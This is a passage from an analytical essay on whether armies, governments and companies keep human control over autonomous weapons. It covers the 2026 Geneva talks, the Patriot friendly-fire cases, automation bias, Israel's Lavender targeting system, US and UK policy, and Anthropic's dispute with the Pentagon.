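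The campaigners no longer ask for C either. In 2018 they opposed any weapon that could select and attack targets without human intervention, as Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018) records. Stop Killer Robots now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The Red Cross makes similar proposals, and ICRC (2026) would limit the permitted weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which rules out a farmhouse that soldiers are using as a shelter. Under such a treaty, a machine could attack an empty missile launcher without anyone's approval. This is B with an added ban on targeting people, and it fits the dignity argument much better than C does, although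 an attack on a tank could still kill its crew.

### Five days in November

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the September text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding agreement. The conference ended with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The experts' group will recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding.

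*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

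The experts' 2021 instructions already used the verb "elaborate", asking them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 governments asked them for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. That is slow progress. The president of the conference and the UN's disarmament chief both called the result a "significant achievement", according to Anews. The Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity.

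Russia had already given its reasons in September, when its delegate said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that he had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. He called human control important for obeying the law but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, so Russia endorses the words "human control" but rejects any common version of the rule. In November, Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the presence of the European Union and campaign groups.

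According to the Lieber Institute, American officials have argued throughout the talks that the law already demands human judgment where it matters, that people remain accountable in any case, and that a fixed standard would handicap armed forces whose adversaries ignore it. In September the American delegation also said that the technical and legal questions needed several more years, and in November it proposed a five-year timetable. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Americans were seeking consensus while the Russians stalled in bad faith.

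According to the same report, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred an agreement without binding force. This is consistent with Türkiye's steady opposition to a treaty, but less so with France's position, since its delegate said in September that it could accept a mandate for negotiations. India asked for more time to deliberate and did not want the talks to stigmatise new technology.

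China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. But its 2022 working paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons narrowly, as lethal systems that no human controls at any stage, that nobody can switch off once started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn in unexpected ways. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. If a weapon must meet all these conditions to be banned, as the paper suggests, a drone with an off switch would not be banned, however freely it chose its targets.

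The supporters' best argument was Austria's warning that, without a common rule, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could weaken the law that everyone claims to be applying. Austria also doubted that more discussion would settle questions that ten years of discussion had left open. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said the Brazilian ambassador, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

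Since the Convention works by consensus, each of its 128 members can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa and South Korea argue against this because it would leave out the major powers. This happened with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which most of the General Assembly's members adopted in 2017. It is binding law, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, Israel and the United States would mainly bind armies with little to give up. It might still make the weapons disreputable, as the landmine treaty did for years even among countries that hadn't joined. But if the treaty gave rise to customary law, states that had objected throughout could claim exemption.

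### Pledges about nuclear launch

The powers that cannot agree on human control over drones have agreed more easily on human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

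Both statements support D, the rule that a person decides on any nuclear launch, but the 2022 promise also covers the warnings and assessments that reach a leader before she decides. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so a president who launched because of a false alarm from an AI system would not have broken it. The difference may matter to governments. In February 2023 the United States put the broader wording into a draft declaration on military AI, then dropped that wording from the version it endorsed with other countries that November.

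The rule that humans must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is easier to accept because a nuclear power gives up almost nothing by following it, whereas a side that waits for human approval before its drones attack may lose the fight. No leader wants a machine to make the most important decision of her life, and each side is safer if the other's leader decides too. Even the Soviet Union, which in the 1980s built a system to retaliate if its leaders were killed, reportedly rejected a fully automatic version and left the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker.

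Russia is not known to have made a pledge like the one in Lima. The existing pledges are statements of policy, with no inspections and no penalty for withdrawal, and the 2022 text calls the decisions they cover "sovereign". As far as anyone knows, every nuclear power follows D. But customary law requires more than uniform practice. States must also believe that the law requires the practice, and none of these governments has said that the law obliges it to keep a person in charge. For the same reason, fifty years of restraint did not amount to a legal ban in the 1996 case. A government that automated its launch system might break a pledge, but it would be hard to name a specific legal rule it had broken.

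## What armed forces do with autonomous functions

For decades before diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, navies had guns that could shoot down a missile without anyone approving the shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx naval gun, the Aegis ship defence system, the Patriot missile battery and loitering munitions like the Harpy as weapons that can, under defined conditions, choose and attack targets without a person firing each time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces have air defence systems of some kind. If C, the rule that a person approves each attack, is socially robust, we should see it in what such forces do.

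### Six seconds

The US Navy wanted an automatic gun because missiles had become too fast for gunners to stop. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, and by about 1980 the US Navy had accepted the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire 4,500 rounds a minute.

In a typical engagement, radar picks up an object and a computer works out its course and speed. The computer compares these with stored profiles of missiles and aircraft, and checks whether the object is in a zone where the weapon may fire. Many systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. In manual mode, the weapon then waits for an operator to authorise the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, so the crew can move from "in the loop" to "on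 the loop" by turning a switch.

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship in the Red Sea, a defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about six seconds. A sailor might have time to press a stop button but could hardly investigate what was coming. Naval News' *Close Call in the Red Sea* describes an automatic mode for such conditions, in which the gun finds and destroys targets on its own.

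Using the gun this way fits B, the rule that humans set and limit the targets, place and time of an attack. But the captain's control over targets depends on how well the stored profiles match what the captain wants to hit. Engineers decide how broad to make each profile long before anyone sees the target. A narrow profile may exclude a missile that flies more slowly than expected, and a broad one may include a friendly aircraft.

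### Two friendly aircraft

The risk is greater with the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft as well as missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the system's automatic mode came into use. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, was told by one of the contractor's engineers that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded.

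The US Army first used the Patriot's automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles. Bode and Watts note that the army claimed to have destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, but a congressional report put the Patriot's overall success rate below 9%. Hawley recalls that the army came home very pleased with the Patriot, then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned against relying on automatic mode.

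In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software's profile for such missiles was very broad because engineers had based it on missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification friend-or-foe system had failed without its crew knowing, so it did not respond to the battery's signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had a poor picture of what else was flying. They had about a minute to decide, and the missile they fired killed both airmen.

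The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, notes that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired without anyone deciding to launch. Its interceptor found no ballistic missile, homed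 in on a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

A person may well have approved the attack on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided to engage and launched the missile, although Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode, in which the operators could mainly just stop it from firing. Nobody approved an attack on the F-18 or knew that it was the target.

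Defense Science Board (2005), a review by a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18% of its eleven engagements. When enemies are so much rarer than friends, even software that seldom mistakes a friend for an enemy will be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

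Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss. This seems too strong, since the inquiry found that a working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. Automation made the crew depend on other equipment, several parts of which had failed.

After the second incident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. The army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley reports that training was not much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. The United States thus required more human approval, even though waiting for it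 can take too long when a ballistic missile is on its way.

### How far control has thinned

Bode and Watts think the Patriot's problems are typical. They catalogued the automatic functions of 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Gunners in the Second World War kept enemy aircraft in their sights themselves, even if the gunsight corrected their aim, while today's operators watch a screen and may have a few seconds to object. Bode and Watts conclude that control has become "meaningless" in some situations, because operators do not understand how the system classifies targets, do not know enough about what is happening around them, or cannot question what they see on the screen.

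Bode and Watts discuss Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The crew was operating a short-range Tor-M1 system and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. They had received a warning over their network that cruise missiles were coming. According to an Iranian commander, they tried to get permission to fire but could not reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode. If so, the attack complied with C, since a person chose to fire, although he had no adequate way to check what he was firing at.

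These cases don't show how often control fails, because Bode and Watts selected them for their failures. And if the Iranian crew fired manually, a rule against automatic firing would not have saved the passengers. The study does establish that an operator can be present and formally in charge but unable to tell an airliner from a missile in the time he has. The problem also occurs with newer equipment and in larger armed forces. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

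### Munitions that look for a target

Operators launch the Harpy into an area they have chosen, where it circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. CNAS (2014) noted that the technology was decades old and not very sophisticated, and asked why states had not already built more such weapons. They may have had moral objections, or commanders may not have wanted to use an expensive munition without knowing what it would hit. The scarcity of these weapons is therefore only weak evidence that armies accepted C.

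Loitering munitions have since become common. Bode and Watts (2023) cite their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. Many carry cameras and can attack vehicles or people. In 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. Journalists widely reported the incident as the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle, but Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, note that it is difficult to verify which mode the drone was in.

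In Ukraine, both sides use drones that hold on to a target after jamming cuts the radio link, once a pilot has selected the target on screen. Of the claims about autonomous functions in Ukraine, this is the best supported and the least troubling for C. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. She drew largely on interviews with Ukrainian officials and developers, so the figures are estimates from people who build and use the drones, not results of an independent trial. If the figures are even roughly right, armies can overcome much of the jamming problem without giving up C.

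There is much less evidence that drones choose new targets after losing the link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to do this, but gives no example. In 2023 a Ukrainian company, Saker, told New Scientist that its drone had already attacked on its own on a small scale and could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, but this is a manufacturer's claim about its own product. Ukrainian military intelligence called Russia's V2U drone autonomous and found a powerful American-designed computer module in captured examples. The module makes that claim plausible, but doesn't show whether the software chose the target on a particular flight.

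Ukraine is interested in autonomy because it is short of soldiers, as well as because of jamming. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that front-line units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have, and that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants drone operators off the battlefield. The ultimate aim is full autonomy. The near-term plan is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which keeps a person in the loop but makes the radio link even more important.

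### Lists of targets in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support systems are software that proposes targets for a person to approve. How much control this approval gives the person depends on how people use the software.

The most detailed testimony comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers quoted in an April 2024 article by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and, at its peak, listed about 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army had approved this use of the system after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time.

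If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were mistakes. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of wrongful strikes. But the review could probably catch very few errors, because checking a person's sex does not show whether he is a militant or only shares a militant's name.

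The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said its procedures required a separate assessment of the expected military gain and civilian harm before each strike. This reply is partly compatible with the officers' account, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. But the military and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender was for, and outsiders cannot settle that without the system's records.

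Less is known about the American strikes on Iran in 2026. US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that connects sensors and algorithms to human decision-makers. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's operations in Britain and Europe, called it "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Palantir has an interest in saying this as the supplier, and the remark leaves open who approved the targets, how long they took and how many proposals they rejected. The Defense Department's usual assurance that a human operator has always been in the loop leaves the same questions open, because it would be true even if an officer approved every proposal without reading it.

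### When approval is only formal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer recommends without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave some volunteers in a simulated cockpit a computer aid that was usually right. These volunteers missed events the aid failed to mention, and they followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid monitored the instruments better. People might be more careful when a mistake could kill someone, but the Patriot crews made similar mistakes when lives were at stake.

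Hawley explains why experience can make operators more biased toward trusting an automated system. When the system works for months, they come to see checking it as a waste of time. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators also get less practice at doing the task themselves, so they are slower to notice that something is wrong and less able to take over.

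Operators can also trust a system too little, so telling them to be more suspicious is not a complete solution. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. They believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it climbing. Hawley adds that in a mass missile attack, operators who insist on supervising every shot may be overwhelmed. He thinks crews must learn from hard cases when to trust automation, but he does not oppose it.

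Approval can also be merely formal when the operator has no bias. In an interview with Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that an operator may have as little as ten seconds to decide. An operator whose only information comes from the screen can do little more than repeat the software's conclusion. Approval is more than a formality only when the operator has a second source of information, time to use it, and permission to say no. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide but no good second source.

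The number of targets an operator rejects does not alone show how well he catches the software's errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and two operators each reject 50. The first rejects 45 right targets and 5 wrong ones, which is 5% of each kind and no better than choosing at random. The second removes nearly half the errors by rejecting 45 wrong targets and only 5 right ones. A count of rejections would not distinguish the two operators, since both approved 950 attacks.

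### What practice proves

An attack that nobody approved does not by itself show that C has lost its force. C may never have covered that kind of attack, or the army may have broken a rule it still accepts. "Approval" may also have come to mean less than it did.

C seems never to have covered defence against missiles. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate within meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them. Using an exception that a rule's strictest supporters accept does not violate the rule. This reading would gain support if armies with automatic missile defences kept requiring approval for attacks on trucks, even when jamming made that a disadvantage. It would lose support if they began to call any fast-moving fight "defence". The Patriot already stretches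 the exception because it can also fire at piloted aircraft, to which the campaign's reasons do not apply.

We would expect an army that knows it is breaking a rule to hide or deny what it does, and others to condemn it. The Kargu-2's manufacturer and the Israeli military both answered their critics by insisting that a person decides, which suggests that they think people expect this. Saker, by contrast, told a journalist that its drone had attacked by itself, which suggests that it didn't think it was admitting wrongdoing. But this is only one company's publicity. It would be stronger evidence against a settled rule if a defence ministry openly acknowledged such attacks and its allies said nothing.

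If the meaning of the human control rule is shifting, armies should be accepting less and less human involvement under the same wording. Since 1987 an American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force. Hawley says that developers and commanders consider the requirement for human control met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The requirement could have weakened over time, as the theory that practice makes norms predicts, but nobody ever defined "affirmative human decision", so it may have meant very little from the start. Better evidence would be two manuals from the same army, written ten years apart, that both required approval when only the earlier one also required a second source of information. The Air Force's restrictions on the Patriot after 2003 made approval more demanding and lasted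 at least fourteen years, which is evidence against a steady weakening of the rule.

If the testimony about Lavender is accurate, it fits a shift in the norm better than a simple violation of it, because the officers described a routine their superiors had authorised, not a shortcut they were hiding. For drones that choose their own targets, there is still too little evidence to say what kind of change is under way or how large it is.

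Armies could answer many of these questions from records of how long operators took, what else they consulted and which proposals they rejected, but armies rarely publish such records. Even the Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified. Bode's team relies on manufacturers' brochures, conversations with officials and comparisons with civilian technology. She told Ruigrok that major failures, including friendly-fire cases, had often made people more willing to talk. Researchers therefore know most about the engagements that went wrong, especially those that killed an ally. The British investigators of the Tornado's loss had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses, while a farmer whose tractor was hit by a drone can't demand the flight log.

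## How governments and companies justify keeping or relaxing the rule

Governments talk about autonomous weapons much more readily than they release records of individual strikes. Their justifications may be insincere, but even insincere ones show what they expect people to accept.

Suppose a drone destroys a truck after its radio link fails, and journalists ask the army's spokesman who approved the attack. If he says an operator had already chosen the truck, he is denying that the army broke C, the rule that a person approves each attack. His denial suggests that C is strong, because he expects trouble if he admits a breach. But it is weak evidence when nobody outside the army can check the drone's records, because he could then lie with little risk.

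He might instead plead an emergency, saying that nobody approved the attack but enemy troops were about to overrun a position. He then accepts C for normal conditions, but how often it applies depends on how often the army declares an emergency. Or he might reinterpret C by saying that the commander approved the attack when she launched the drone. That keeps the word "approve" but requires only B, the rule that humans set and limit the targets, place and time of an attack.

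A government spokesman might say that nobody approved the attack and nobody had to. Such open rejection is the clearest sign that the norm of human control has lost its force, but only if the government used to accept the norm. If it never did, the rejection doesn't show a change in its position.

### What the Pentagon promised

The United States has never accepted C for most weapons. A working group led by Paul Scharre drafted Directive 3000.09, and Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it in November 2012. The directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" and told designers to test weapons under realistic conditions. The deputy secretary could waive the senior officials' review of an autonomous weapon if the military need was urgent. Supervised defences for bases and crewed ships were exempt from that review unless they selected people as targets.

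A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would have outlawed the automatic modes of the Phalanx and the Patriot, which American forces had used for decades. Nor was such a rule necessary for the directive's stated purpose of preventing unintended engagements. If testing and tight limits prevent more unintended engagements than an operator would, they serve that purpose better.

Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The new edition kept the phrase about human judgment, added the department's ethical principles for AI, and extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed ships and vehicles. It relaxed the review slightly, but there had never been a requirement for approval to remove.

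The American military came closer to endorsing full autonomy in April 2026, when it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop and expects a future in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

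A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This answer is compatible with the doctrine if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But the department can decide which decisions are "critical" and therefore need a person. The answer also suggests that officials still expect the public to dislike autonomous attacks, even while their planners prepare for them.

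In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The deadline passed by the end of September, but the latest publicly known edition of the policy directive is still the one from 2023. Before any update was known publicly, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

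A new directive that merely omits C would therefore be no evidence that the United States has abandoned it. If the Pentagon dropped the senior review, or the limits on time and area, that would be more informative, because those requirements give B most of its content in American policy.

### Britain keeps the option open

British ministers long relied on a narrow definition of "autonomous". Under military doctrine from 2017, a machine counted as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No such weapon existed, so ministers could truthfully say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not plan to build any, regardless of what its other weapons could do without an operator.

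In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence changed its policy to require "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. Britain had therefore accepted B in writing four years before newspapers reported that it might relax the rule. By November 2024 the ministry's rulebook on AI called for "appropriate human oversight", a phrase that The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, presents alongside the American one.

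The ministry still tells the public that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the 2022 formula "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, since the formula does exclude a weapon that nobody supervises or limits, but *Killing By Code* is right that an outsider can't use it to predict whether a given drone over a given town would need an operator's approval.

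In late May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain's defence ministry was reconsidering whether a human must always choose the targets. Barrientos's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* reports that Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there might be "exceptional circumstances" for removing people from targeting decisions. Semafor quotes a British defence official's reason: "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". *СМИ рассказали, в какой стране могут разрешить ИИ выбирать цели на войне*, from the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, attributes that reason to Carns himself and adds that he wanted humans involved but thought it must always be possible to take them out.

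Carns was arguing in advance for an emergency exception. He treated human involvement as normal, which suggests that the norm carried some weight with him or his audience. He apparently left open who would declare the circumstances exceptional and whether the limits on area and time would still apply without an operator, and the effect of the exception depends on both. If those limits still applied, the exception would fit the 2022 policy; otherwise, Britain would be giving up B as well as C.

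The remark may not bind the present government either. By September, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary of the summer (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). Burnham has since signed agreements on military AI with Ukraine and the United States. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes these as covering battlefield data, shared technology and helping the countries' forces work together, not who approves an attack.

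The ministry is blunter in its presentations to industry than in its policy. In March 2026, its targeting staff showed companies slides about the Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The principles on the slides included "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it", according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

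"Automation" in the first principle includes software that sorts photographs or matches a target to the nearest gun, and an army could automate all of that by default while a person still approved every shot. The principle therefore doesn't show that the ministry has dropped human approval, but staff who follow it have to justify adding a person rather than removing one. The second principle is harder to defend. Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards are extra steps, so expecting them to speed up targeting is like expecting friction to speed up a moving object.

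The project's stated aim is to act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030, according to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. But having many targets is a different problem from having little time. One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If an officer spent 20 minutes checking each one, the work would take 1,000 hours a day and require 125 officers on eight-hour shifts. An army could find that many trained staff, though it is a lot, but more staff wouldn't help with a missile that will arrive in six seconds.

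Armies can also save time by letting lower-ranking people approve attacks. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war, ministers and generals will have to leave the approval of most strikes to mid-level or even junior commanders. This would reduce oversight but still be compatible with C. A government that says approval is too slow should therefore explain whether it means approval by any person or only by a minister.

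### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, showed that a company can refuse to supply what a government wants. It already worked with the military. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon asked it to accept "any lawful use" of its technology, but Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

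Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a public statement on 26 February. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital for defending democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable.

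Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons depends on current facts. He named what would have to change and offered to help change it. His statement that these weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of professional troops sounds closer to principle, but he limited it to weapons without proper oversight. By contrast, he objected to mass surveillance because it was incompatible with democratic values, a problem that more accurate surveillance software would not solve.

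Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons operating without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. In public, the two sides therefore agreed that such weapons were unacceptable for now and disagreed about who should decide when that changes. A government can reasonably object to a supplier having a veto over its military policy. But its assurance that it doesn't want a certain weapon is worth less if it refuses to put that assurance in a contract.

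On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned the government's powers over a supplier, not whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets.

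OpenAI, a rival company, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the contract barred its systems from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. According to OpenAI, the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at the time, so a later rewrite of Directive 3000.09 should not loosen the clause. But the clause adds little to the directive, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Amodei's version would have excluded fully autonomous weapons even where the directive permits them.

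Anthropic's refusal also did not cover decision support. American forces used technology from Palantir and Anthropic against Iran to shorten the time between choosing a target and striking it, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал*, a Bulgarian account of a Guardian report. If the objection is that the technology is unreliable, it also applies to target lists when the people approving them have no time to check them.

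Other companies have moved further from the rule. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but withdrew the promise in February 2025, when its executives wrote about global competition and said that democracies should lead in AI. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, comes closer to rejecting the rule on moral grounds. He argues that a smarter weapon would be better than a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. This is a good reply to people who accept landmines, but not to those who want an operator to make the distinction. All these companies also profit from selling military technology.

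### Reasons that would survive a better machine

People who oppose autonomous weapons only because they are unreliable should change their minds when the machines improve. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has done so. In 2014 he chaired a university commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants or avoid disproportionate harm. Vesti.bg reports that he now thinks AI can assess whether a target is legitimate, whether it has been correctly identified and whether civilians would die. He would let a machine attack people as well as equipment, provided that humans set its moral framework and someone supervises it.

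Omand gives two reasons, the progress of AI and the acceleration of war, but they don't have equal weight. AI's progress is new information about what machines can do, though a system that can discuss proportionality may still apply it badly under fire. The acceleration of war is an incentive to relax the rule, since faster missiles make waiting for human approval more dangerous but don't improve the machine's judgment.

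Some of the International Committee of the Red Cross's objections to autonomous weapons depend on the state of the technology. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough. By design, the ban would no longer cover a weapon once people learned to predict its effects. The Red Cross also proposed limits on the duration, area and scale of attacks with other autonomous weapons, and these limits depend largely on how well a commander can foresee the results.

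The Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on practical difficulties, such as recognising that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Better sensors might solve those, but the Red Cross also argued in a 2018 paper on ethics that human dignity depends on how a decision to kill is made as well as on its outcome. That objection would remain even if the machines recognised every surrender, so a Red Cross official convinced that they worked very well could give up most of the other limits and still oppose their use against people.

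The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, relies more on principle. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, says that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment. On this view, machines will always lack it, because moral judgment belongs to persons and programming cannot produce a person. Someone who doesn't share the Church's account of persons can ask for further argument, but data on machines' error rates will not settle the disagreement.

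*Antiqua et nova* also warns that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort. This objection is contingent because it depends on how leaders behave when they no longer have to risk many soldiers. But unlike most contingent objections, it could become stronger as the weapons improve, because a government with accurate drones might start a war that it would not have started with unreliable ones.

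Neither institution's reasons justify C in full, since both are mainly trying to keep machines from choosing which people to kill.

### "Our rivals will do it"

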